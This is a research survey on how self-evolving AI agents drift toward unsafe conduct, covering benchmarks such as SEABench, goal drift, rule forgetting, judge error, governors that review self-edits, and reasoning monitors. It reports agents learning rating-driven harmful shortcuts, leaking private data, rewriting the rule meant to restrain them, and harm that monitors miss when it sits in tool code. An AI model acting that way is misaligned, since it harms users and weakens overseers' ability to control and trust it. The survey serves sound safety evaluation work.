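Learning can make an agent behave worse even when nobody attacks it or trains it to misbehave. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that handles a task). For weights, workflows and some forms of memory, they gave the same safety tests before and after learning, so a changing environment cannot explain the differences.

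In one memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved strategies from them. In a workflow experiment, an automatic search improved how Qwen2.5-72B handled programming tasks over 20 rounds. The researchers then asked both systems to write harmful code.

| System | Refused, before | Refused, after | Attack succeeded, before | Attack succeeded, after |
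|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Optimized workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but the rate of successful attacks rose by only 20. After learning, a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate the increase in harm, and counting only successful attacks would understate how much less cautious the agent had become. The optimized workflow, which looked innocuous, generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which made responses to harmful requests more harmful.

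Repeated tests have shown both gradual and sudden deviation. When Shao and colleagues trained two small models on tasks that the models had generated themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory was stable until round 60 of 100, when its conduct suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The experimenters tested this agent on only ten queries every ten rounds, so each answer changed the measured rate by 10 percentage points. Comparing only the first and last rounds would not have shown when the change happened, and the timing pointed to the likely cause.

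The refund case also shows why written rules may not be enough, because an agent can harm the company without breaking any explicit rule. In a larger experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. A language model and a human judged whether the agent's next response served the real interests of the user or the company. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the histories. With them, the average unsafe rate was 71.8 percent, which fell to 51.4 percent when the instructions described memories as references rather than rules. Because the researchers wrote the histories so that a harmful shortcut earned good ratings, the results show that agents can pick up such shortcuts, but not how often they would do so in real work.

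Two tool experiments measured how often agents behaved unsafely, not whether their behavior changed. In the first, which had 25 cases, an agent was given a harmless task for which it might build a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to write files outside its folder. The unsafe rate averaged 65.5 percent across eight models and ranged from 56 to 76 percent. There was no matching agent that attempted only the second task, so it is unclear how much of this came from reusing the tool. In the second experiment, agents reviewed public software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. The best of six models refused only 7.28 percent of the projects, but its refusal rate rose to 69.0 percent when it was told to assess safety first, so much of the original failure reflects what the agents had been asked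 to do.

### Frozen agents and selected tests

SEABench, released in September 2026, gives each evolved agent a paired frozen agent. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, built a simulated personal assistant's workspace with 89 linked files, including a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The 48 task sequences cover every combination of these features:

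- three writable surfaces, which are the parts of the harness that the agent may change: controller files (its standing instructions), memory, or tools and skills;
- four areas of work: personal administration, professional activities, computer use, and coordination of appointments and social plans;
- four types of harm: privacy violations, carrying information or permissions into the wrong context, presenting guesses as facts, and skipping safeguards such as authorization.

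In each sequence, the agent first works through five tasks it can learn from. The experimenters then switch learning off and give it five safety tests. Across three models, the evolved and frozen agents each took the same 720 tests. The evolved agents completed 47.2 percent of the tasks and the frozen agents 35.7 percent. But the evolved agents had safety failures in 316 tests, or 43.9 percent, while the frozen agents had none.

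| Group of evolved agents | Failures in 240 tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Controller files | 93 | 38.8% |
| Memory | 89 | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |

The failures often began with an update that was too general. After some tasks on insurance and benefits, one agent wrote a permanent instruction to include full membership numbers in all such work. It later included them, along with bank details, in a casual message to a friend about dinner. Another agent effectively rewrote the rule that was supposed to restrain it by adding an instruction to assume standard delegation thresholds when a task needed approval.

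The zero for frozen agents is partly built into the design. Das and colleagues began with twelve candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the frozen agent completed safely. An automatic procedure then revised each test up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent would fail and the frozen agent would pass. This procedure can find such a version even if the two agents are identical. Suppose each agent fails a test 24 percent of the time, at random. On one try, the chance that a particular agent fails and the other passes is 0.24 × 0.76, or about 18 percent. Over six independent tries, the chance of at least one such result is about 70 percent. The agent required to pass would have no failures on the tests selected this way.

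To guard against accidental contrasts, SEABench requires a separate judge to trace each failure to something the agent saved while learning. Results from the wider pool of candidate tests also suggest a real effect, though a much smaller one. In 3,435 attempts each, evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32.2 percent) and frozen agents 833 times (24.3 percent). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, only the frozen agent in 242, and both in 591. The difference in failure rates is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 43.9 in the selected tests. Even this figure may be too high, because the procedure was revising the candidates to increase the contrast. Das and colleagues report very small p-values for this pool, but these should also be read with caution because the calculation assumes that successive versions of the same test are independent.

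The wording of the tests also matters. The request for the dinner message explicitly asked for the membership numbers and bank details. Das and colleagues count their disclosure as a privacy violation, but someone who measures deviation from the user's instruction could disagree. Other tests referred to the user's "usual" note or a "standing preference," which only the evolved agent had learned. SEABench provides good evidence that a useful update can cause harm in a later task. Estimating how often this happens in ordinary work would require tests chosen before anyone had seen how either agent performed.

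Das and colleagues also looked for deviation in the agents' reasoning. In Kimi K2.5's written reasoning, the share of identified risks that remained unresolved rose from 27.8 percent in frozen agents to 46.6 percent in evolved ones. A monitor that read this reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the harmful outputs caused by controller or memory changes but only 54.8 percent of those caused by tools and skills, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool's code. In the summaries of reasoning available from GPT 5.6 Luna, unresolved risks did not increase. Scoring reasoning alone would therefore miss many violations, so a scorer also needs to check actions and outputs.

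### Drift during a long session

An agent can deviate from its instructions even when it saves nothing between tasks. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that each managed a simulated stock portfolio. For example, a model might be instructed to minimize carbon emissions while emails and news articles urged it to pursue profit. The study measured deviation against a baseline run with the same goal but without these pressures, and used 20 random seeds per condition.

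Their scores separate what the agent does from what it fails to do. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, and ψ the share of its final portfolio that conflicts with the goal. With b for the baseline run and e for the evaluation run,

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e),

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b).

For example, an agent that invests 80 percent of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure has an action score of 0.2. The inaction score applies when the agent first pursues a temporary goal and should then sell the investments it made for that goal.

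When agents were given a simple statement of the goal and faced outside pressure, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Stronger instructions lowered these scores. Inaction was generally the larger problem after a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, but its inaction score reached 0.72 in the hardest condition, after 64 steps of pursuing profit. The models date from 2024, so these results provide little evidence about current agents, but drift through action and drift through inaction are still worth separating. For the purchasing assistant, a conduct anchor could include a standing weekly order that breaks a newly announced rule. The assistant might then fail by leaving that order active, even if it placed no improper orders itself.

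Arike and colleagues also tested whether the drift came from the conversation or from the portfolio. When they cleared the conversation but kept the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the time spent on the temporary goal. Their other experiments suggest that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. A frozen purchasing assistant could drift in the same way during a long session, so its sessions need to be the same length as the learner's. Starting each anchor in a fresh conversation would then help isolate the effect of what the learner has saved.

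Both scores count movement toward the assigned goal as zero, because it is harmless and was uncommon in these tests. As with forgetting, a signed difference would keep random variation from looking like drift.

### Forgetting a rule that has not changed

An agent may also stop following a rule when its task changes, even though the rule stays the same. Coursey and colleagues measured both rule violations and forgetting in three robot simulations. In one, a two-legged robot modeled on a cheetah runs under a fixed speed limit while losing and regaining a leg. Each step above the limit adds 1 to its cost. The researchers report the reward at the end of each task, the total cost during training, and how much reward the robot loses between leaving a task and returning to it, scaled by the range of rewards.

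| Method | Final reward | Scaled forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Constrained policy optimization, which has built-in safety limits, kept costs low but forgot the most. Safe EWC, one of two methods developed by Coursey and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and protects network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It had the lowest cost, with little forgetting. Experience replay, which mixes old experience into training, also looks fairly safe, but mainly because the robot never learned to run well and was too slow to break the speed limit. These results are averages over five seeds, and the spread was often large. The standard deviation of the cost was 1,182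 for experience replay and 452 for Safe EWC, each larger than the method's average cost.

In another simulation, a robot arm must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The measure is the mug's tilt in degrees at each step, added up over a 500-step episode. The total reflects the severity of accidents as well as their frequency, but it also depends on when they happen. A mug lying on its side adds 90 per step, so one that falls with 490 steps left and stays down adds 44,100, while one that falls with ten steps left adds only 900. Reporting the number of spills separately would make the total easier to interpret.

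Violations under constrained policy optimization rose sharply when the arm moved from the faucet to the button, and again when it later returned to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC avoided these spikes but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for constrained policy optimization.

The forgetting scores do not capture these spikes because Coursey and colleagues calculate them from reward or task success. A similar score for conduct would be

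rule forgetting = violation rate on returning to a task − violation rate when last leaving it.

The company could compare the purchasing assistant's unapproved imports at the end of the import block with those after 50 returns. An increase beyond any seen in the frozen agent would suggest that the assistant had forgotten to apply the approval rule to imports, even if it still filed the forms correctly.

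### Pass or fail, or by degrees

A pass-or-fail score discards information about how close the agent came to failing. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead assign each interaction a probability p of being beneficial. Their simulation framework, SWARM, combines signs of task progress, rework, errors found by checkers, and the other party's engagement into a score v between −1 and 1. It then calculates

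p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)).

The average of 1 − p over accepted interactions is the expected rate of harm. Suppose the purchasing assistant's orders fall from p = 0.85 to p = 0.60. With a pass mark of 0.5, every order still passes, but the expected rate of harm rises from 15 to 40 percent. In a companion experiment, a simulated agent gradually cut its costs by 98 percent over 579 interactions while the quality of its work declined. It still passed every pass-or-fail check, but all of the graded measures detected the decline.

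The probabilities need checking before anyone relies on them. Since v cannot exceed 1, p cannot exceed about 0.88, so even a flawless interaction contributes about 12 percent to the expected rate of harm. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they did not calibrate the formula against human judgments and that most of their agents follow scripts. In one test with language models, agents with explicit safety instructions scored slightly worse because the scorer rated cautious language as less cooperative. A purchasing assistant that refused to reveal a competitor's quote might also lose points if the supplier became less engaged.

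Evaluators can keep a pass-or-fail score for clear rules and add a graded measure to reveal gradual decline. Human reviewers can check the graded measure by examining a sample of orders with p near 0.6. If the probabilities are accurate, about 60 percent of those orders should be sound.

### Errors by the judge

When a language model decides whether an agent broke a rule, its mistakes change the measured deviation. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of acceptable actions that it correctly passes. If r is the true violation rate,

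measured rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

With 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, the invented experiment's results would look like this:

| Agent | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, start | 4% | 8.4% |
| Frozen agent, end | 5% | 9.25% |
| Learner, end | 17% | 19.45% |

The true difference of 12 points at the end appears as 10.2 points. The ratio between the two agents is distorted more. The learner breaks the rules 3.4 times as often as the frozen agent but appears to do so only 2.1 times as often. When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real violations.

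If the experimenter knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

r = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the learner, this gives (0.1945 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.17. The correction also increases random error, here by a factor of about 1.18, and uncertainty about the judge's error rates adds more.

Das and colleagues compared their safety judge, which ran on Kimi K2.5, with human labels. The judge found every violation but raised two false alarms, so 92 percent of the violations it reported were real, which implies 23 real violations. If all 70 human-labeled judgments concerned safety, the judge correctly passed 45 of 47 acceptable responses, a specificity of about 96 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 30 of 720 responses from a perfectly safe agent. The frozen agents' score of zero is therefore further evidence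 of how the tests were selected, since on a fresh set of tests the judge would probably have raised some false alarms even if the agents had behaved perfectly.

The correction can fail if the judge makes different errors for the two agents. Suppose the learning assistant has started to write "approved under standing authority" on its orders, and the judge sometimes accepts the claim. If sensitivity falls to 70 percent for the learner but stays at 90 percent for the frozen agent, the measured difference shrinks to 6.8 points. Correcting both rates with the original figures would give 8 points, when the true difference is 12. To avoid this, the company needs people to label a sample of each agent's orders without knowing which agent placed them, so that it can correct each agent's rate using the judge's errors for that agent.

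## How can the effect of governance be isolated?

To isolate the effect of governance, the experimenter switches learning and the governor on and off independently, which gives four arms, each a group of runs under the same condition. Comparing the governed learner with the ungoverned one shows how much the governor changes the learner's conduct. The experimenter also needs the two arms without learning to check whether the governor improves a non-learning agent just as much.

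All four arms start from the same agent, follow the same drift schedule and attempt the same anchors. The table gives final results for the invented purchasing assistant, averaged over many runs. Rule-breaking counts only violations that took effect, not orders that the governor stopped.

| Arm | Rule-breaking | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 5% | 55% |
| Frozen agent with governor | 4% | 55% |
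| Learner | 17% | 65% |
| Learner with governor | 9% | 62% |

The governor removes 8 points of rule-breaking from the learner and 1 point from the frozen agent. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

(17 − 9) − (5 − 4) = 7 points.

Learning adds 12 points of rule-breaking without the governor and 5 with it, which gives the same difference of 7 points. Learning also raises task success by 10 points without the governor and 7 with it, so the governor reduces that gain by 3 points.

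A governor can produce a positive interaction even if it treats learners and frozen agents the same way. If it stopped half of all forbidden orders from either agent, it would remove 8.5 points from the learner's rule-breaking and 2.5 from the frozen agent's, an interaction of 6 points. Comparing proportional reductions helps to check for this. Here, the governor removes 47 percent of the learner's rule-breaking and 20 percent of the frozen agent's, so its effect on the learner is larger by either measure.

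### Separating the governor's effects

The assistant's governor reviews both self-edits and orders. To separate these effects, the company can test the governed learner's checkpoints with and without the governor attached. Suppose rule-breaking is 9 percent with the governor and 12 percent without it. The governor then prevents 3 points of rule-breaking by stopping orders during the test. The other 5 points come from differences in what the assistant learned under governance. If the governor failed after deployment, rule-breaking could rise to about 12 percent.

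Some of those 5 points may come from the governor accepting fewer edits, and so fewer bad ones, rather than from good judgment about edits. As a control, the company could keep the order checks but replace the edit review with a lottery that accepts the same share of edits. If rule-breaking were 11 percent under the lottery and 9 percent under the real review, only 2 points would come from telling good edits from bad ones.

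A no-drift control shows whether these effects depend on changes in the environment. Running all four arms with and without drift would take eight arms, but the company needs only six. Its frozen agents keep nothing between tasks, so it can test them on the anchors in the original version of the simulated world instead of running a second stream. Only the learner, with and without the governor, needs a full stream without drift.

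### A governor that blocks every change

A governor that rejects every edit looks very safe because it turns the learner into a frozen agent. The table assumes that all three versions start with the same assistant and that both governors check orders in the same way.

| Governor | Rule-breaking | Task success | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 65% | 10 points |
| Selective | 9% | 62% | 7 points |
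| Blocks every edit | 4% | 55% | 0 points |

The governor that blocks every edit is the best of the three if the company scores only rule-breaking. The company therefore needs to score learning too, and to decide beforehand how much rule-breaking it can accept. It would choose the selective governor if its limit were 10 percent, but at 5 percent it would have to block every edit until it found a better governor.

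### Measuring the governor's decisions

Final scores do not show how often the governor decided correctly. To measure this, the experimenter saves every proposed edit, including the rejected ones, and tests each in a copy of the agent as it was at the time. These tests use tasks that the governor never sees. Suppose the assistant proposes 60 edits during a run:

| Effect on hidden tasks | Proposed | Accepted | Rejected |
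|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| No clear effect | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Harmful | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The governor accepted 30 percent of the harmful edits and rejected 20 percent of the useful ones. About 8 percent of the edits it accepted were harmful. This last figure also depends on what the assistant proposes, so it could fall merely because the assistant proposes better edits.

Good proposals can be rare. In *HELIX* (2026), only 2 of 64 evolved harnesses solved more tasks than the original, and 23 solved none. Suppose a governor accepted 90 percent of improvements and rejected 90 percent of other candidates. From these 64 harnesses, it would accept an average of 1.8 improvements and 6.2 other candidates, so most of the accepted candidates would not be improvements.

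The records should also cover four other aspects of the governor's work:

- **Delay:** how many tasks pass between a failure and the adoption of a remedy, with separate counts for proposing the edit and reviewing it.
- **Cost:** the model calls, computing time and human time spent on reviews, including reviews of rejected edits.
- **Reversals:** how many accepted edits the governor later undoes, how long they were in force, and whether undoing them was right.
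- **Standards:** whether the governor still gives the same verdict on the same edit.

To check whether the governor's standards change, the company could write 20 harmful reference edits and submit them to a copy of the governor at every checkpoint. If the copy rejected 18 at the start and 12 at the end, the governor would have become more lenient. A governor based on a language model may give different verdicts on the same edit by chance, so the company should submit each edit several times. After a legitimate rule change, the company needs to check which reference edits are still harmful.

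### Gates that test each edit

One way to govern learning is to test a proposed edit before adopting it. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, describe a system in which one component proposes changes to the harness and another decides whether to commit them. A candidate must pass three checks:

- **Current gain:** it improves performance on validation tasks from the current family by at least a set amount.
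- **Retention:** among a sample of earlier tasks, no more than B of those that the current harness solves fail under the candidate.
- **Validity:** its outputs and actions follow the required formats and the limits of the environment.

If several candidates pass, the system chooses the one with the best current performance and uses retention to break ties. Kang and colleagues call the earlier tasks anchors, but the governor uses them to select edits, so they cannot serve as the experimenter's hidden anchors. The study uses separate test tasks for its final scores. The model that writes the edits doesn't see the individual anchors, but it receives summary statistics about them and the governor's settings, so some information still leaks.

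The study compares a strict version, which allows no lost anchors (B = 0), with one that has no retention limit. The table gives the average final score and, in parentheses, average forgetting in percentage points.

| Tasks and model | Without learning | Strict retention | No retention limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.12 | 61.74 (2.64) | 62.98 (10.94) |
| Text questions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.65 | 70.65 (0.27) | 76.10 (0.40) |
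| Text questions, Qwen3.6-27B | 62.00 | 62.00 (1.27) | 66.15 (7.87) |
| Image tasks, Qwen3.6-27B | 46.77 | 68.92 (0.22) | 67.96 (0.81) |

Strict retention reduced forgetting in every comparison, but its effect on the final score varied. With DeepSeek on text questions, it lowered the final score by 5.45 points and prevented only 0.13 points of forgetting. On image tasks, the strict version had a slightly higher final score.

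The third row shows why low forgetting is not enough. The strict version forgot little, but its average was no higher than that of the model without learning. Its scores still changed on individual tests, rising by 6.2 points on arithmetic and 1.8 on one set of factual questions, and falling by 6.8 on logic and 1.2 on another factual set. Learning may not explain all of these differences, because the comparison model answered without the starting harness. A frozen agent with that harness would be a better baseline.

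A separate experiment varied the retention limit on text questions. The final average was 61.25 when an update could lose no anchors, 63.46 when it could lose one, 62.04 when it could lose three, and 60.13 with no limit. Forgetting rose steadily from 0.39 to 3.45 points as the limit loosened. Allowing a small loss may help, but Kang and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, and the best and second-best averages are only 1.42 points apart. Because the limit applies to each update separately, an agent that loses one anchor per update can lose many over a long stream, so a governor should also limit the total loss since the start.

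These experiments isolate the effect of the retention check rather than governance as a whole, because both versions still require an edit to be valid and produce a current gain, and no learner adopts every edit. In the household simulation, replaying old tasks could disturb the environment, so the governor doesn't test candidate edits on them. Instead, a language model uses records of past tasks to predict what each edit will break.

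In Chen and colleagues' tests on drifting streams, Meta-Harness accepted any edit that improved performance on validation tasks from the current block. An edit that helped with imports could therefore pass even if it damaged returns or removed an approval step.

Accuracy on a small validation set can also rise by luck. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of success on each of 50 tasks, and an edit has no effect. If the agent attempts each task once before the edit and once after it, a governor that requires a gain of at least one task will accept the edit about 46 percent of the time. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that edits informed by a validation set need fresh validation, and that an average gain does not guarantee that performance is retained in every group of tasks.

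Results for published methods suggest that this is a practical problem. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares harnesses evolved by Meta-Harness and a similar method, Self-Harness, with the original harnesses in 24 combinations of method, harness and benchmark. The evolved harness scored below the original in half of them, by up to about ten points. More testing did not reliably help, as Self-Harness used the most test attempts of any method but did not perform best.

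Other gates check the form of an edit. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver*, each proposed lesson must state when it applies, what went wrong and how to repair it, and the system merges similar lessons. This keeps the memory orderly, but harmful lessons can also fit the format, including the purchasing assistant's note that familiar suppliers need no approval.

### Supervision by written feedback

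A governor can also try to steer learning with advice. In *ANCHOR* (unrelated to anchor tasks), Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, rather than a human, as the supervisor of agents that train on tasks they create themselves. The supervisor reviews the agent's proposed tasks, reasoning, outputs and results. It can request another attempt, and it writes feedback that goes into the agent's instructions for later training steps. It does not directly accept or reject weight changes.

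The table gives results for Qwen3-8B trained with the R-Zero method. The third row is a useful control because it adds fixed safety instructions without any feedback. The last column comes from 41 cases in which the agent's supplied memories encourage a harmful shortcut that earned good ratings in the past.

| Version | Code score | Math score | Attacks that succeeded | Shortcuts resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
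| Before training | 61.2 | 39.2 | 19.2% | 61.0% |
| Trained | 65.5 | 44.7 | 12.8% | 34.1% |
| Trained with fixed instructions | 65.3 | 44.8 | 11.2% | 43.9% |
| Trained with ANCHOR | 64.6 | 44.9 | 7.9% | 73.2% |

Supervision made the trained model safer with little loss of skill, and fixed instructions alone do not explain most of the improvement. The trained model resisted 30 of the 41 shortcuts with ANCHOR and 14 without it. The untrained model resisted 25, but it was not tested with the supervisor, so the interaction between training and supervision is unknown. If the supervisor's feedback had also helped the untrained model resist 16 more shortcuts, it would have resisted all 41, and the interaction would be zero.

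The supervisor was also instructed to look for attempts to please users with unnecessary gifts or excessive apologies. Some of the shortcut cases test for similar behavior, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of misconduct. Results for other models were weaker. Training raised the rate of successful attacks on one three-billion-parameter model from 15.6 to 24.1 percent, and ANCHOR reduced it only to 22.5 percent.

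Shi and colleagues also varied how often the supervisor reviewed the agent's work. Reviewing 30 to 40 percent of the opportunities gave most of the benefit. An experimenter who tests only full supervision could therefore overestimate how much review effective governance requires.

### Seven ways to organize review

The structure of governance can matter as much as its strictness. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) compares a single agent with groups of language-model agents organized according to seven historical political systems. Some groups pass work along a chain, some work in parallel, one votes, and two have gates where a reviewer can reject a proposal. The table gives average scores on 23 office tasks, such as managing calendars and drafting emails, for the single agent and four of the structures.

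| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Mongol Empire: a chain without gates | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo Japan: parallel groups without gates | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Tang China: one gate that returns work for revision | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States: five gates that reject work outright | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |

No structure was best for every model. The Tang structure had the highest score with MiniMax and the lowest with Gemini. With Kimi, its gate rejected some proposals up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without any approval. The group scored almost the same as a single Kimi agent while using about 22 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A governor that works well with one model may therefore block nearly everything with another, so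 it needs to be tested again when the model changes.

The gap between the best and worst structures was 8 to 12 points on a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, compared with 57 to 61 points on the office tasks. Each combination of model, structure and benchmark had only one run, so some rankings may be due to chance.

This study provides little evidence about governing an agent that learns, because none of the agents kept changes between tasks and the scores did not measure rule-breaking. The structures also differ in their number of agents, roles and instructions, so it is hard to attribute a result to review alone. With MiniMax, the Tang structure used 92,000 tokens per task and the single agent 9,000, so Tang's higher score may partly reflect more computing. More computing cannot explain every result, though, because with Gemini the Edo structure beat the single agent by 24 points while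 using slightly fewer tokens.

### Equal budgets

Learning and governance both use computing that an agent could spend on its tasks instead. A learner that gets five attempts may beat a frozen agent that gets one, even if it has learned nothing useful. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, therefore gave every method a budget of five attempts at each of 89 computer tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared four ways to use the budget:

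- **Repeated sampling** makes five independent attempts.
- **Refinement** lets each attempt build on the one before.
- **Harness evolution** revises one harness for all tasks after each round. It uses a method called Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that searches outside sources for harnesses.
- **Task-specific revision** changes the harness separately for each task.

The table gives success rates averaged over three models. In the first column of results, the agents received no test results and had to submit one answer. In the second, they received test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

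| Method | No test results, one answer | With test results, any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Task-specific revision | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness succeeded about 68 percent of the time. Harness evolution without test results did not improve on this rate, and with test results it did worse than both repeated sampling and refinement. The budget counted only attempts at the tasks, so the harness methods had extra model calls for writing their edits.

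Wang and colleagues also tested whether an evolved harness helped with new tasks. They used 45 tasks to evolve it, ten to select the best version and 34 for the final test. The average success rate was 63.2 percent with both the original and the evolved harness. The experiment provides no evidence that the improvements carried over, though with only 34 test tasks and two runs per model, it could have missed a gain of a few points.

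Another equal-budget comparison also ended in a statistical tie. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), an evolved harness succeeded on 65.7 percent of simulated household tasks, compared with 64.2 percent for both the original harness and a simpler method that rewrites text.

Harness changes did help in unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues compared refinement under a fixed harness with task-specific revision, allowing each 2,000 actions per game, on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where the agent must discover the rules by playing. Revision raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that compared successive screens. These gains show that an agent can adapt to a game while playing it, but they don't show whether its changes would help in the next game.

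The invented purchasing company can apply the same principle to its frozen assistant. Suppose learning and review use as much computing as two extra drafts of every order. The company could let the frozen assistant write three drafts and send the best one. If this raised its success rate from 55 to 61 percent, the governed learner's lead, at 62 percent, would shrink from seven points to one. The ungoverned learner should also get enough extra drafts to match the computing the governor uses. The company would then measure rule-breaking again in each arm, because choosing among drafts could change how often an assistant breaks the rules.

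Comparing the assistants with equal computing budgets during the stream can still understate the value of learning. A useful customs note takes computing to write only once and may help with hundreds of later imports, while extra drafts use the same amount of computing on every order. The company should therefore also compare the assistants on new orders after learning has stopped, with the same computing budget per order.

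## How many runs make a result reproducible?

Reproducing another group's result can mean getting the same output from the original code, repeating the experiment with new random numbers and reaching the same conclusion, or reaching that conclusion in a different simulator. The number of runs matters most in the second case, because a difference between two agents in a handful of runs may disappear when the experiment is repeated.

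Getting identical output is often impossible with a language-model agent. Experimenters usually start a program's random-number generator from a recorded number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. But as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out, fixing this sequence alone does not guarantee the same result. *Habitats* (2026), a framework in which agents' objectives evolve, lists the three seeds behind its results. These seeds control the simulated environment and the agents' exploration, but the hosted Gemini model received no seed, so a complete rerun may give different results. If a group publishes every reply from the model, others can recalculate the scores exactly, even if they can't reproduce the replies.

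Repeating an experiment in a different simulator can show whether the result depends on details of the first one. Suppose the invented purchasing company finds that its governor reduces the learner's rule-breaking by 8 points. If the effect depends on how the simulated suppliers word their messages, another 100 runs in the same simulator will only measure it more precisely. A second simulator with separately written suppliers and forms would be a better check of whether the effect holds more widely.

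### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same agent can differ for at least eight reasons. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Source | What might differ between runs | What the experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A supplier delivers late in only one run | Derive each random number from a label and record it |
| Drift times | The customs form changes at a different task | Fix the time, or record it for every run |
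| Task order | Returns come before imports | Counterbalance the orders |
| Model sampling | The same request leads to a different order | Add runs |
| Update rule | The same failure leads to a useful note or a misleading one | Repeat the whole learning process |
| Governor | The same edit passes once and fails once | Submit reference edits several times |
| Judge | The same order counts as a violation only once | Score a sample twice and compare it with human labels |
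| Hardware | A rounding difference changes the model's next word | Record the hardware and software, and add runs |

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same setup. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

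Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Even at 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token, rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still make the output vary between runs. The standard deviation did not fall at temperature 0 for any combination of model and harness. Choosing 0 for reproducibility also made DeepSWE-preview a much weaker agent, which solved 20.4 percent of the tasks at 0 and 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature.

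### Why early differences grow

A small difference between runs can change the outcome. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. These agents kept nothing between tasks, so the failure did not affect later ones, but a learning agent may save a lesson from the failed attempt and use it in the next task.

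A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each task gives the agent's ability a random push, up or down, with standard deviation s, and a fraction a of the accumulated effect carries over to the next task. If xₙ is the accumulated effect after n tasks, then

xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + new push.

With a reset after every task, a is 0 and the standard deviation between runs stays at s. With a = 0.9, it rises to about 2.3s and levels off. With a = 1, it keeps growing as s√n and exceeds 12s after 150 tasks. If early mistakes cause further mistakes, a is greater than 1 and the runs diverge even faster.

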